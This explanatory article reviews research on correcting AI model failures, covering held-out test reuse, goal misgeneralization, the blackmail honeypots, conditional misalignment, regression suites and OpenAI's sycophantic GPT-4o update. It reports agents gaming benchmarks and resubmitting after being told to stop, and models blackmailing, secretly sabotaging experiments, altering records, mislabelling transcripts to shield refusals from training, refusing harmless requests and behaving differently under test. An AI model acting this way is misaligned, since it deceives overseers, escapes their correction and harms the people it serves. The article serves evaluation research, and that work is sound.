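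A larger experiment with jailbreaks had a similar result. Three teams, each with eight agents, optimized for different benchmarks. The median agent's best method closed 69.3, 24.2 and 79.2 percent of the gap on the three teams' respective benchmarks. The researchers then tested each team's winning method on three benchmarks that the team had not optimized for. For every team, the average score changed by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

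### A method that did not reach production

Anthropic had already studied automated researchers in the spring. The goal was a better way to train models, not corrections to known failures, but the study is a useful comparison because it included a trial on a production model. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the problem of training a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. A score of 0 means that the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means that it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

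Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked for a combined 800 hours on a task that involved judging which of two chat replies was better. They reached a score of 0.97, while two researchers who spent a week adjusting existing methods reached 0.23. In tests on new domains, the agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on programming. Their second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made programming results worse.

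Anthropic then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system and found no statistically significant improvement. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, puts the gain at half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical account calls it one of the top-performing ideas and lists its score as 0.78, well below the best method's 0.97. The trial is therefore weaker evidence against the best method than the summary implies.

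Wen and colleagues attribute the poor result to the method's reliance on the strong model already having a fairly clear preference between two replies. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to correct the teacher's mistakes. They suspect that a better way of asking the model would have helped. They also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features specific to the data and models used to develop them.

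In its summary, Anthropic recommended letting agents test their ideas on several domains and datasets during the search, and the August study used several benchmarks at once. This may be why its methods transferred more reliably, although the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. The August study did not repeat the hardest test, which was whether a method found on a small model works on a production one. Its agents searched for a correction directly on the early version of Opus 4.8, so neither study has shown that this kind of transfer works.

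### Dividing generated examples into training and test cases

A developer who has one bad conversation and no benchmark needs another source of test cases. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that generates both the training data and the tests from a single example of a failure. The agent proposes "hypotheses", which are categories of prompt that might cause the same failure, and writes 20 harmful and 20 harmless prompts for each. In the experiments, it produced roughly 50 to 60 hypotheses per failure.

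The agent assigns about 70 percent of the data to training, 20 percent to validation and 10 percent to an out-of-distribution test. The validation prompts are new but come from the same hypotheses as the training prompts. The out-of-distribution prompts come from hypotheses never used in training. A random split would put prompts that closely resemble the training examples into the test. For the legal assistant, splitting by category would mean keeping all the criminal questions out of training, rather than a random tenth of the questions on every subject.

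The corrected Qwen-2.5-7B model failed on 5.3 percent of the out-of-distribution sycophancy prompts. On a sycophancy benchmark written by other researchers, its score for sycophantic behavior fell from 68 to 42 percent. The two tests measure somewhat different things, so the exact gap between their results isn't meaningful. But much more sycophancy remained on the outside benchmark, as one would expect if a single generator's prompts resemble one another even across categories.

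Out-of-distribution tests are not necessarily harder, either. For one type of jailbreak, a simpler method that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison failed on 19 percent of the validation prompts but only 12.7 percent of the out-of-distribution ones.

### How a held-out test wears out

Suppose the legal assistant's developer runs a held-out test, finds that the model still invents criminal cases, adds criminal examples to the training data and runs the same test again. The second score is less trustworthy than the first, because the first influenced the correction. After many rounds, the developer will have kept some changes that raised the score only by luck on these particular questions. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes this process as overfitting to the held-out data. It can happen even if nobody reads the questions, because the scores alone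 carry information about them. Chen and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they write that an agent cannot overfit a benchmark whose examples it never sees.

*Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives formulas for the cost of avoiding the problem. If a developer fixes T versions in advance and tests them all on the same questions, the number of questions needed is

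n = ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²)

where ε is the largest acceptable error and δ is the chance that any of the T estimates exceeds it. For an error of 5 points and a 5 percent chance, one version needs about 740 questions, and 150 versions need about 1,740. These are worst-case guarantees, so they are larger than the estimates a developer would usually work with. The formula fails once the result for one version influences the next. The simplest safe alternative is to write a fresh test for every round, which for 150 rounds would take about 261,000 questions in total.

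Few developers can do that, and in practice reuse has often done less harm than the theory allows. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that when researchers built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two long-used image-recognition benchmarks, models generally scored lower on the new images. But the models that had done better on the old test also did better on the new one, and reuse had caused little or no overfitting. A reused test may therefore still rank versions correctly when it no longer gives a reliable failure rate.

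That evidence comes from people publishing image classifiers over several years. Automated agents can use a test hundreds of times in two days, and some deliberately try to exploit its noise. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, and one of these repeats reached the top three of its leaderboard. In case studies from the organization Arcadia Impact, reported in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, one agent dismissed the public score as uninformative and began optimizing the held-out score directly. Another submitted more than ten near-duplicates in a row because the highest score would count. In a different run, agents resumed resubmitting the same text after the researchers had told them to stop.

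Wen and colleagues found that limiting the number of submissions suppressed this behavior only when the limit was very strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Another defense, from the 2015 paper on holdout reuse, is an algorithm that controls what a developer learns from each use of the test. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, such methods add random noise to the results, which in the worst case allows quadratically more uses than the standard procedure.

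A test also loses its value when its answers leak. If a scoring service accepts unlimited submissions, someone can work out the answers one at a time by changing a single answer, resubmitting, and checking whether the score rises. Anthropic reported in August that Claude can cheat by extracting test answers from a remote scoring service. More often, the questions reach the training data, because developers train models on text from the web, which may include published benchmarks. If the old and the corrected model have both seen the questions, comparing them may still detect an improvement, but both will look better than they are. If only the corrected model has seen them, the whole improvement may come from memorizing the questions.

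Storing test data in a protected account doesn't rule this out when copies exist elsewhere. Most of the hidden benchmarks in the August study were publicly available, and the agents could search the web, so the study also depended on the program that read the agents' code. Ten of the 39 confirmed cases of cheating involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, which is harder to recognize than a copied question.

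A developer can keep a held-out test useful for longer by saving one set of questions for a single use at the end and replacing any question that has influenced a correction. New scenarios also help keep an audit useful, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 of them. For the legal assistant, a lawyer outside the development team could write the final questions after training ends. The developer would then run them once and report the result, even if it is disappointing. If the developer uses that result to retrain the model, the next version needs new questions.

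## Why do some corrections fix only the prompts they were tested on?

Each of the several hundred tenancy examples shows the legal assistant citing a real decision or stating that none was found. A model could learn to match them by citing a decision only when it has evidence that the decision exists, which is the rule the developer wants. It could also match them by being careful only when a question mentions a landlord, or only when the answer is short, and go on inventing cases in long memos on criminal law. All of these rules produce the same answers on the training examples, so which one the model learns depends on other things, such as what it had already learned and which change to its weights is easiest to make.

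### Rules that fit the same examples

Researchers call the general problem goal misgeneralization. According to *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), it tends to arise when several possible goals lead to similar behavior on the training set but different behavior outside it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, point out that it can happen even when the developer has specified the goal correctly. A developer could therefore check every tenancy answer, find no mistakes, and still end up with a surface fix.

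Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, found behavior in commercial models that seems to result from such accidental rules. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5+8=13, it replied that this was incorrect and gave the correct answer as 5+8=13. The model evidently knew the sum, and something about the form of the question triggered a habit of contradicting the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused an ordinary programming request that contained the words "invoice" and "voucher". Murray and colleagues argue that training data shows models what to do but rarely where to stop doing it. They could not inspect the commercial models' training data, but they traced similar failures in Tülu 3, an open model, to specific patterns in its published data.

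They also reworded each prompt that caused these failures 20 times and collected 100 answers to every version. The failures usually continued at only slightly lower rates, because the rewordings kept whatever feature the model was reacting to. A correction that depends on such a feature would presumably also keep working when the prompts are reworded.

The learned rule can also be too broad. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on examples that were all appropriate in their own setting, then testing them in a setting where the same behavior was wrong. Misbehavior increased, which nobody could have predicted by checking the examples one at a time. In the tests on gender equality, the rate rose from 0.6–3.4 percent, depending on the model, to 29.2–51.1 percent. In the tests on privacy, it rose from at most 2.4 percent to 11.9–31.2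 percent.

### Anthropic's correction of blackmail

The fullest public account of a developer trying to avoid a surface fix concerns blackmail by AI models. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes experiments in which a model handled email at a fictional company and was instructed to serve American interests. The model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and would replace it that day with a system that had opposite goals. The researchers wrote the emails to suggest that honest objections would fail. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs, and most of the 16 models tested, from several developers, did so at least sometimes. This kind of test, a simulated situation that gives the model an opportunity to misbehave, is called a honeypot evaluation.

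Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the behavior came mainly from a gap in safety training, rather than from Anthropic's training accidentally encouraging it. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools, whereas Alex could act by itself. When they ran a reduced version of that training on a smaller model, misbehavior in the honeypots fell slightly and then leveled off.

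One hypothesis is that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned from its original training text, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AI. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. This suggests that the safety training had partly attached good behavior to a character called Claude who talks to users.

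The obvious correction was to train the model on situations like those in the test. The researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI with a strong goal could achieve it by acting unethically, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model declined. Fine-tuning Sonnet 4 on these transcripts reduced its average rate of misbehavior only from 22 to 15 percent across three honeypots, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

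They then changed the answers by generating each transcript with extra system prompt instructions that encouraged openness and respect for rules. They deleted those instructions before training. The new transcripts more often discussed why the unethical option was wrong, while many of the old ones had ignored it. Training on these transcripts lowered the rate to about 3 percent, and a larger set of the same kind lowered it to about 1 percent.

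The difference may arise because a refusal without a reason is consistent with many rules. For example, an agent that answers its urgent emails and never considers blackmail might be honest, or it might only be busy with the emails. Fewer rules are consistent with an answer that includes the reason. Kutasov and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, and they say they lack a full account of why several of their methods work.

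### Training on advice

The next set of examples, which they call "difficult advice", looked much less like the test. Here a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defenses should be allowed to cut more of the network without human approval. The assistant declines to pick a number and discusses what went wrong in an earlier blackout, who should make the decision and how to speed up the approvals. With 3 million tokens of such conversations, the model did as well on the honeypots as with 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. (Tokens are the words and pieces of words in which a model processes text.)

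| Data used to fine-tune Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount | Misbehavior on the three honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios in which the model declines | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of scenario, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More scenarios with ethical reasoning | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

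The models in the last two rows look the same on the honeypots, but they differed on a broader automated audit that was unlike either model's training data. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on scenarios like the honeypots did not reduce misbehavior on the audit. The model trained on advice had the best overall score of those they compared.

The advice differed from the test, but it was effective only after the last step of preparing the data, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the misbehavior rate was 19 percent, hardly better than with no correction. Because the answers for the test-like scenarios were prepared differently, comparing the two can't show how much of the advantage came from moving the dilemma to the user.

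Anthropic used the test-like scenarios in only two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models in situations far from those scenarios. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison alone doesn't prove much, but it agrees with the controlled experiments on Sonnet 4.

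Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on scenarios similar to an evaluation's is risky because it makes misbehavior harder for developers to detect without making it much less common. Without such training, a low blackmail rate is some evidence about how a model handles other dilemmas, but after it, the rate is mostly evidence about blackmail. In a shorter version of their account, they say that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail evaluation. Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence of a general improvement because the model was trained on similar scenarios. Opus 4.5 was not, so its score is better evidence.

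They accept direct training in some cases. If a model is vulnerable to one jailbreak, they think it sensible to train on that jailbreak, because removing that vulnerability is the whole aim. They treated blackmail differently because they considered it a symptom of a much broader fault. Direct correction would probably suit the legal assistant if it kept giving the wrong date for one statute, but not if it invented sources. A developer may not know at the start which kind of fault it has. Anthropic's procedure is to form a hypothesis about the cause, test it by experiment, and then look for a correction that improves a held-out evaluation.

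### Documents, stories and unused tools

Kutasov and colleagues got further improvements by training models on generated documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AI systems that behave well, none of which contained situations like those in the tests. With a large set of these, the blackmail rate in one series of experiments fell from 65 to 19 percent. When they then trained several versions of a small model with reinforcement learning, the versions that had started out better behaved remained so.

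Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety conversations also helped. The model never needed the tools and the users' requests were unchanged, but performance on the honeypots improved faster, a small but significant effect. One would expect this if the earlier training had accidentally linked safe behavior to conversations without tools.

Similar methods have had worse results elsewhere. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's open model, on documents, then on example conversations, and finally with reinforcement learning based on a constitution. The model's rate of lying about facts fell after the first two stages but returned almost to its original level after the third. The third stage also raised the rate of subtly misaligned answers on another test from the original model's 1 percent to between 15 and 40.5 percent, depending on the version of the constitution.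 No answers were severely misaligned. These experiments used a much smaller model and a different training procedure, so they don't refute Anthropic's findings. But a developer who copies the method would have to measure again after each later stage of training.

Kutasov and colleagues state similar limits. They ran most of their experiments on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, using Anthropic's training systems, so other developers may get different results. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards. Opus 4.5's rate of zero applies to the current evaluations, and they say they cannot rule out other situations in which Claude would take harmful action on its own.

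### A search for other failures

Two months later, in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) reported a search for such situations. They wrote simulated deployments in which an agent's misconduct could plausibly do harm and ran them with Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool. They then read the transcripts and revised the scenarios to draw out clearer failures. The 14 models in the study included Opus 4.5 and several of its successors, all trained after Anthropic changed its methods.

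In one scenario, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to withdraw its consent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. None of the five Claude models tested did this secretly, but in 39 of their 100 runs they blocked or changed the experiment without permission and told the team. In another scenario, the founder of a failing startup asks an agent to alter records that show a suspicious payment to him. DeepSeek V4 altered the records in all 20 runs, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8 and Opus 4.8 in 1.

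Claude models did worst at labeling transcripts. Lynch and colleagues showed a model a transcript in which another AI refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether that AI had followed the instruction, which it had not. When the prompt said that the correct label would be used to train such refusals away, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4 percent of 90 calls. When the prompt said that the incorrect label would be used to train them away, the error rate fell to 3.3 percent. The transcripts were the same, so the stated consequence must have caused most of the errors. With a stricter definition of following an instruction, Opus 4.8 gave the correct label 92.2 percent of the time. A developer that uses one model to grade the correction of another could avoid this source of error by not telling the grader what the grades are for and by defining the failure precisely.

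A fourth scenario shows how a narrow definition can hide a failure. Opus 4.5, acting as an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic, came to believe that the company had published a misleading safety result. After the system blocked its email to outside auditors, the model gave a hesitant employee the evidence and helped her word a question for a private channel shared with researchers at other AI companies. A later 20-run test recorded no disclosures by Opus 4.5, but the grader counted only cases in which the model itself sent out confidential information. Lynch and colleagues had no reliable automatic way to count cases in which it coached someone else. They had also revised the scenario since the original transcript, which probably lowered the disclosure rate.

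The researchers collected 20 runs per model in each of the three agent scenarios, which they consider enough to show that a behavior recurs but too few to rank the models. Even a model with no failures in 20 runs could have a true failure rate of up to about 14 percent. A larger sample would not remove the bias introduced by adjusting each scenario until particular models failed. A low rate for another model may only mean that nobody looked for the version of the scenario that would make it fail. The researchers also chose the subjects of the labeling transcripts, mass surveillance and the treatment of AI systems, because Claude models often care about them.

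These results rule out the claim that Claude models trained with the new methods no longer act against their operators' instructions. They don't show that the correction of blackmail failed, because the new scenarios test different behavior. The study also has no baseline from older models such as Opus 4, so it can't show whether, or how much, the newer models improved in these situations. In several transcripts, Claude acted for ethical reasons, so training on ethical reasoning might make unauthorized interventions more likely. Testing this would require comparing otherwise identical models with and without that training.

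Lynch and colleagues report that, in the original blackmail scenario, Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 percent when researchers suppressed internal signals associated with recognizing a test. This is direct evidence that the zero rate overstated how well the correction worked, but it applies to one of the two models that Anthropic had trained on test-like scenarios.

### Safety in chat and misconduct in agents

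A correction can also work throughout one kind of use and fail in another. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an experiment that MacDiarmid and colleagues published in November 2025, on models that had learned to exploit flaws in the rewards of their training tasks and had become more broadly misaligned as a result. MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave these models safety training on chat-like prompts, using reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between answers determine the reward.

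Misalignment fell to zero in chat-like tests, so a developer who tested only in chat would have seen a complete success. But up to 70 percent of the original misalignment remained in tests where the model worked as an agent. This is the highest figure from several evaluations, so the average was presumably lower. The likely reason is the one Kutasov and colleagues gave for blackmail in Claude 4, because in both cases the safety training consisted of chat and the failures occurred when the model used tools.

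### Failures that return with a cue

Dubiński and colleagues looked for much smaller differences between the test and the situation in which the failure occurs. They tried three remedies for emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow narrow bad training. In the one most like an ordinary correction, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck. When they asked the same questions but used a system prompt to tell the model to format its answer as a Python string, as if it were writing code, the rate of misaligned answers rose about tenfold, to 0.41 percent.

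A failure rate of 0.41 percent is still low. Similar models without the extra training had given misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, and 65 percent with coding cues, so the correction had removed nearly all of the failures. But even a developer who knew about the coding cue would need around 730 clean answers to rule out a rate that low, and without the cue no practical number of trials would reveal the remaining failures.

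The other two remedies, meant to prevent the failure during the original training, left far more misalignment behind. One diluted the bad data with good data. When insecure code made up 20 percent of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time on the plain questions and 22.3 percent of the time with the coding prompt. In a second experiment, 20 percent of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

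The third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behavior seem expected, so that the model is less likely to adopt it in general. Dubiński and colleagues used it on a dataset that teaches a model to answer as Adolf Hitler when a prompt has a certain format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler on 31 percent of such prompts. Most models trained with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" rarely or never did so. Putting that instruction back raised the rate to close to 100 percent. Telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in many runs. The results varied greatly between seeds, and with a different inoculation prompt, a much narrower range of prompts triggered the persona.

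Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can fit bad training data in two ways at once, by shifting its behavior in general and by learning to behave badly when it encounters particular features of the data, such as code templates. The remedies mainly reverse the general shift, which is also what standard tests measure. The remaining narrow cues can trigger broad misbehavior. For example, a coding prompt can bring out harmful advice or extreme opinions on subjects unrelated to code.

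These were small experiments with deliberately bad data and no reinforcement learning. The effect also weakened under conditions closer to commercial training. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers, the inoculation prompt brought out misalignment in 11.6 percent of answers, compared with 21.6 percent when it learned from another model's. In a separate test on DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data reduced the rate further. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent in Anthropic's own training environments, though they tested without the inoculation prompt. Schreiber and Goldstein found that developers can often avoid emergent misalignment by stopping training early. In their experiments with medical data, this prevented the spread to general untruthfulness in 67 percent of cases.

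### Looking for the cue

A developer who knows which training data caused a failure can include features of that data in the test. For example, if the legal assistant learned from badly sourced student essays to invent cases, some test questions should ask for an essay. Some questions should also leave out the features of the tenancy examples, in case the correction depends on them.

Finding the responsible data is often difficult. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) generated records of AI agents at work by telling a model to act harmfully, then deleted the harmful actions and trained models on the rest. The trained models were still misaligned. The remaining actions apparently carried the tendency, perhaps in their wording or in the order in which the agent used its tools, but the experiments could not establish which. A developer who looked only for visibly bad examples would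 have found none to build a test from.

SURF, a program by Murray and colleagues, can search for failures without access to the training data. It starts with a list of features that a prompt might have, such as being in Russian or demanding a one-word answer. It combines up to five features at random, has a language model write prompts that fit them, and scores the replies for a failure that the developer has described. In the next round, it is more likely to choose features that appeared in the worst cases. After several rounds, all 75 prompts it found for Sonnet 4.5 produced an unjustified refusal, compared with 1 percent of those for Opus 4.5. These are not failure rates, because SURF keeps the prompts that best trigger the failure. The feature list also came from prompts in a single public dataset, so the search could miss cues that never appear there.

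## How do developers check that a correction broke nothing else?

A correction can completely remove the failure it targets and still cause new ones. The legal assistant might stop inventing cases but start misreading contract deadlines, and tests for invented cases would not detect this. Developers use regression evaluations to look for these new failures.

### Building the suite

The developer first collects a fixed set of tasks that the current system handles well, called a regression suite. The pass rate should be near 100 percent, so that any drop stands out. Anthropic distinguishes these tasks from capability tests, which should start with a low pass rate because they measure progress on things the system still does badly. When the system begins to pass a capability test reliably, the developer can move that test into the regression suite. The suite for the legal assistant might include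 contract summaries, deadline calculations, letters to clients and questions that a real court decision answers.

Each corrected failure then becomes a permanent test. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI*, a guide to running tests automatically whenever software changes, recommends that the team responsible for an incident write a test for it and keep it in the suite. The suite would include the question about the flood and the deposit, with a grader that looks up every case the assistant cites. Without such a test, a developer may not notice an old failure coming back, as the goblins did in GPT-5.5. Anthropic considers 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures enough at first, because early changes to a system tend to have large effects.

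After every change, including changes to the written instructions, the developer reruns the whole suite and compares the results with the baseline. Each trial has to start from a clean environment, because files left over from earlier trials could give the model an unfair advantage that hides a regression. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained such an advantage by examining the version history from earlier trials.

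A suite made of old failures also gives a misleading baseline. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that uses conversations in which people had flagged factual errors by earlier models. OpenAI records whether the new model repeats the flagged error and whether it makes any error. The earlier models are bound to do badly on this test because it was built from their errors. Suppose two models each fail on 5 percent of questions, and their failures are unrelated. On a suite built only from the first model's failures, the first model would fail 100 percent of the time and the second 5 percent, although the second is no better overall. A developer can use such a suite to show that old failures have not returned, but also needs ordinary tasks to show that no new ones have appeared.

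A test that every recent model passes can still detect a regression, so there is a case for continuing to run it. Developers may want to retire such tests because they no longer measure progress. OpenAI dropped two older tests of prompt injection from the Astra card because every recent model passed them.

### Deciding what blocks a release

The developer also has to decide in advance how large a drop will block a release. Suppose the suite has 300 tasks, and the unchanged assistant passes each one 99 percent of the time. It would pass all 300 in only about 5 percent of runs, so a rule that every task must pass would block almost every release. A rule that blocks a release at seven or more failures would block the unchanged assistant about 3 percent of the time. If the assistant's pass rate had fallen to 97 percent, the same rule would block it about 80 percent of the time. The developer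 can set a stricter rule for the few tasks where one failure would be serious, such as showing one client's file to another.

When a score drops, developers often discuss it instead of automatically stopping the release. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares gpt-5-main, the faster of the two main GPT-5 models, with GPT-4o on difficult conversations modeled on real use. The new model did significantly worse in two categories of forbidden content, threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, but OpenAI still released it. The company pointed out that an existing model, o4-mini, had a similar score for hate speech. Its researchers read the sexual outputs and judged the violations to be low in severity. OpenAI promised to improve the model in both categories.

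Scores in three more categories fell, but not by statistically significant amounts, and OpenAI attributed these drops to noise. That may be right, but a real regression too small for the test to detect would look the same. To rule out a regression, a developer has to set the largest acceptable drop beforehand and check that the whole confidence interval stays within it.

Sometimes the tests detect a regression and the developer misjudges how much it matters. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort of Claude Code because the assistant sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen appeared frozen. The company's tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, which seemed a good trade-off. Users said they preferred the higher intelligence, and Anthropic reversed the change about a month later.

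### Regressions behind a better average

The overall pass rate can rise while many individual answers get worse. Suppose the old model answers 900 of 1,000 prompts properly and the new model answers 920 of the same prompts properly, but the new model gives bad answers to 60 prompts that the old model answered properly. The pass rate has still risen by two percentage points.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
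|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 840 | 60 | 900 |
| Old model wrong | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The 60 prompts are negative flips. The negative flip rate (NFR) is their share of all prompts:

NFR = (old model right and new model wrong) / (all prompts) = 60/1,000 = 6%

The measure comes from research on image classifiers at Amazon. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) give the example of a program that sorts a photo collection. An update may reduce total mistakes, but the collection's owner will notice every new mistake on an old photo. Other software that depends on the classifier may also break.

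Yan and colleagues showed that a lower error rate does not get rid of negative flips. Two copies of the same classifier, trained from different random starting points, were both right on 78.3 percent of images, and only one was right on another 10.4 percent. If each copy was the correct one on half of those images, replacing one copy with the other would produce a negative flip rate of about 5.2 percent with no change in accuracy. Replacing a much older classifier with a far better one still produced a negative flip rate of about 3 percent.

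Developers can reduce negative flips during training. Yan and colleagues trained a new classifier to imitate the old one's outputs, with extra weight on the images that the old one had labeled correctly. In one experiment, this lowered the negative flip rate from 6.4 to 2.4 percent, while the error rate stayed close to 30 percent. Imitating the old model equally on all images would also have preserved the mistakes that a correction is meant to fix.

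*Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) applies the measure to language models whose output is a graph, such as a diagram of a sentence's grammar. It also adds the negative flip impact, which is the NFR divided by the new model's error rate. In the example this is 6/8, so 75 percent of the new model's mistakes are on inputs that the old model got right. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends the idea to security, where an updated model can fail on manipulated inputs that the old model resisted.

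With language models, some flips are only random variation. Suppose the old model has a 90 percent chance of answering each of the 1,000 prompts correctly. If the developer ran it twice, about 90 prompts would get a good answer the first time and a bad one the second, more than the 60 in the example. The number would be lower in a real suite, where a model gets some prompts right every time and others never. Even so, the developer should count the flips between two runs of the old model before blaming the correction for the flips between old and new. The developer can then ask both models the 60 prompts several more times to see which regressions are real.

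The distribution of the real flips also matters. If 50 of the 1,000 prompts ask for a filing deadline and 30 of the flips are among them, the assistant now fails more than half of those prompts, even though its average score went up. Averages over users can hide regressions in the same way. The reasoning change was one of three changes that made Claude Code worse in March and April 2026. Each affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like inconsistent decline, and Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation.

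### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI reviewed its April 2025 update to GPT-4o in several ways and still released a serious regression. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update was a set of improvements, but a correction would have gone through the same process.

OpenAI describes four kinds of review. Offline evaluations ran the model on fixed sets of prompts that covered mathematics, programming, chat, personality and general usefulness. In spot checks, which the company informally calls "vibe checks", experienced staff talked with the model and judged how it behaved. Safety evaluations focused on harm by malicious users and on subjects such as suicide and health, and the company could block a launch over them. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but mostly to track overall progress. In an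 A/B test, a small number of users received the new model, and OpenAI compared their ratings, preferences and patterns of use with those of other users.

The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

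The offline results were generally good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. The A/B result was weaker evidence than it appeared, because thumbs-up ratings were part of both the training reward and what the test measured. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would probably do well on both.

Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for a while and the company was researching related problems. OpenAI had to choose between the good numbers and the testers' unease. It launched the model and later called that the wrong decision.

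The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI started the rollback on Monday. It promised to add sycophancy evaluations to the release process and to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B results look good and the only evidence of a problem is a tester's judgment. It also planned to give more weight to spot checks, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

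More regression tests would probably not have caught the problem, because a regression suite detects only the failures someone thought to test for. The testers, who could react to anything the model did, came closest to catching it.

### What OpenAI has measured since

OpenAI published sycophancy results alongside GPT-5 in August 2025. On a fixed set of messages that could draw out a bad response, where lower scores are better, the most recent GPT-4o model scored 0.145, gpt-5-main 0.052 and the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking 0.040. In early A/B tests on real traffic, gpt-5-main was sycophantic 69 percent less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75 percent less often with paying users.

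This is good evidence of a large improvement. However, OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with a reward based on a sycophancy score for conversations like those in real use. If the later measurements relied on a similar grader, they would miss any flattery that the training had also missed. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, calls the reduction a large short-term improvement but raises the concern that training against sycophancy will eventually make it too subtle for users to notice. The published scores can't confirm or rule out that prediction.

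When OpenAI gave its account of the GPT-4o update, its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. By October 2025 it had built a test set for emotional reliance, and *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* uses it to compare two versions of ChatGPT's default model. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested emotional reliance in long conversations with simulated users who adapted to the model's replies, and Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Reliance and sycophancy are related but different problems, so this result can't replace a sycophancy score.

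These behaviors are also difficult to track from one model to the next. OpenAI cautions that it changes its policies, graders and test sets over time, so scores from different system cards are generally not comparable. Tracking a regression across several releases would require running the same test on every model.

### Overcorrection

A correction can also go too far. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may begin to refuse harmless ones that look similar, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. Developers call this over-refusal, and it can raise a model's score on a test that contains only dangerous requests.

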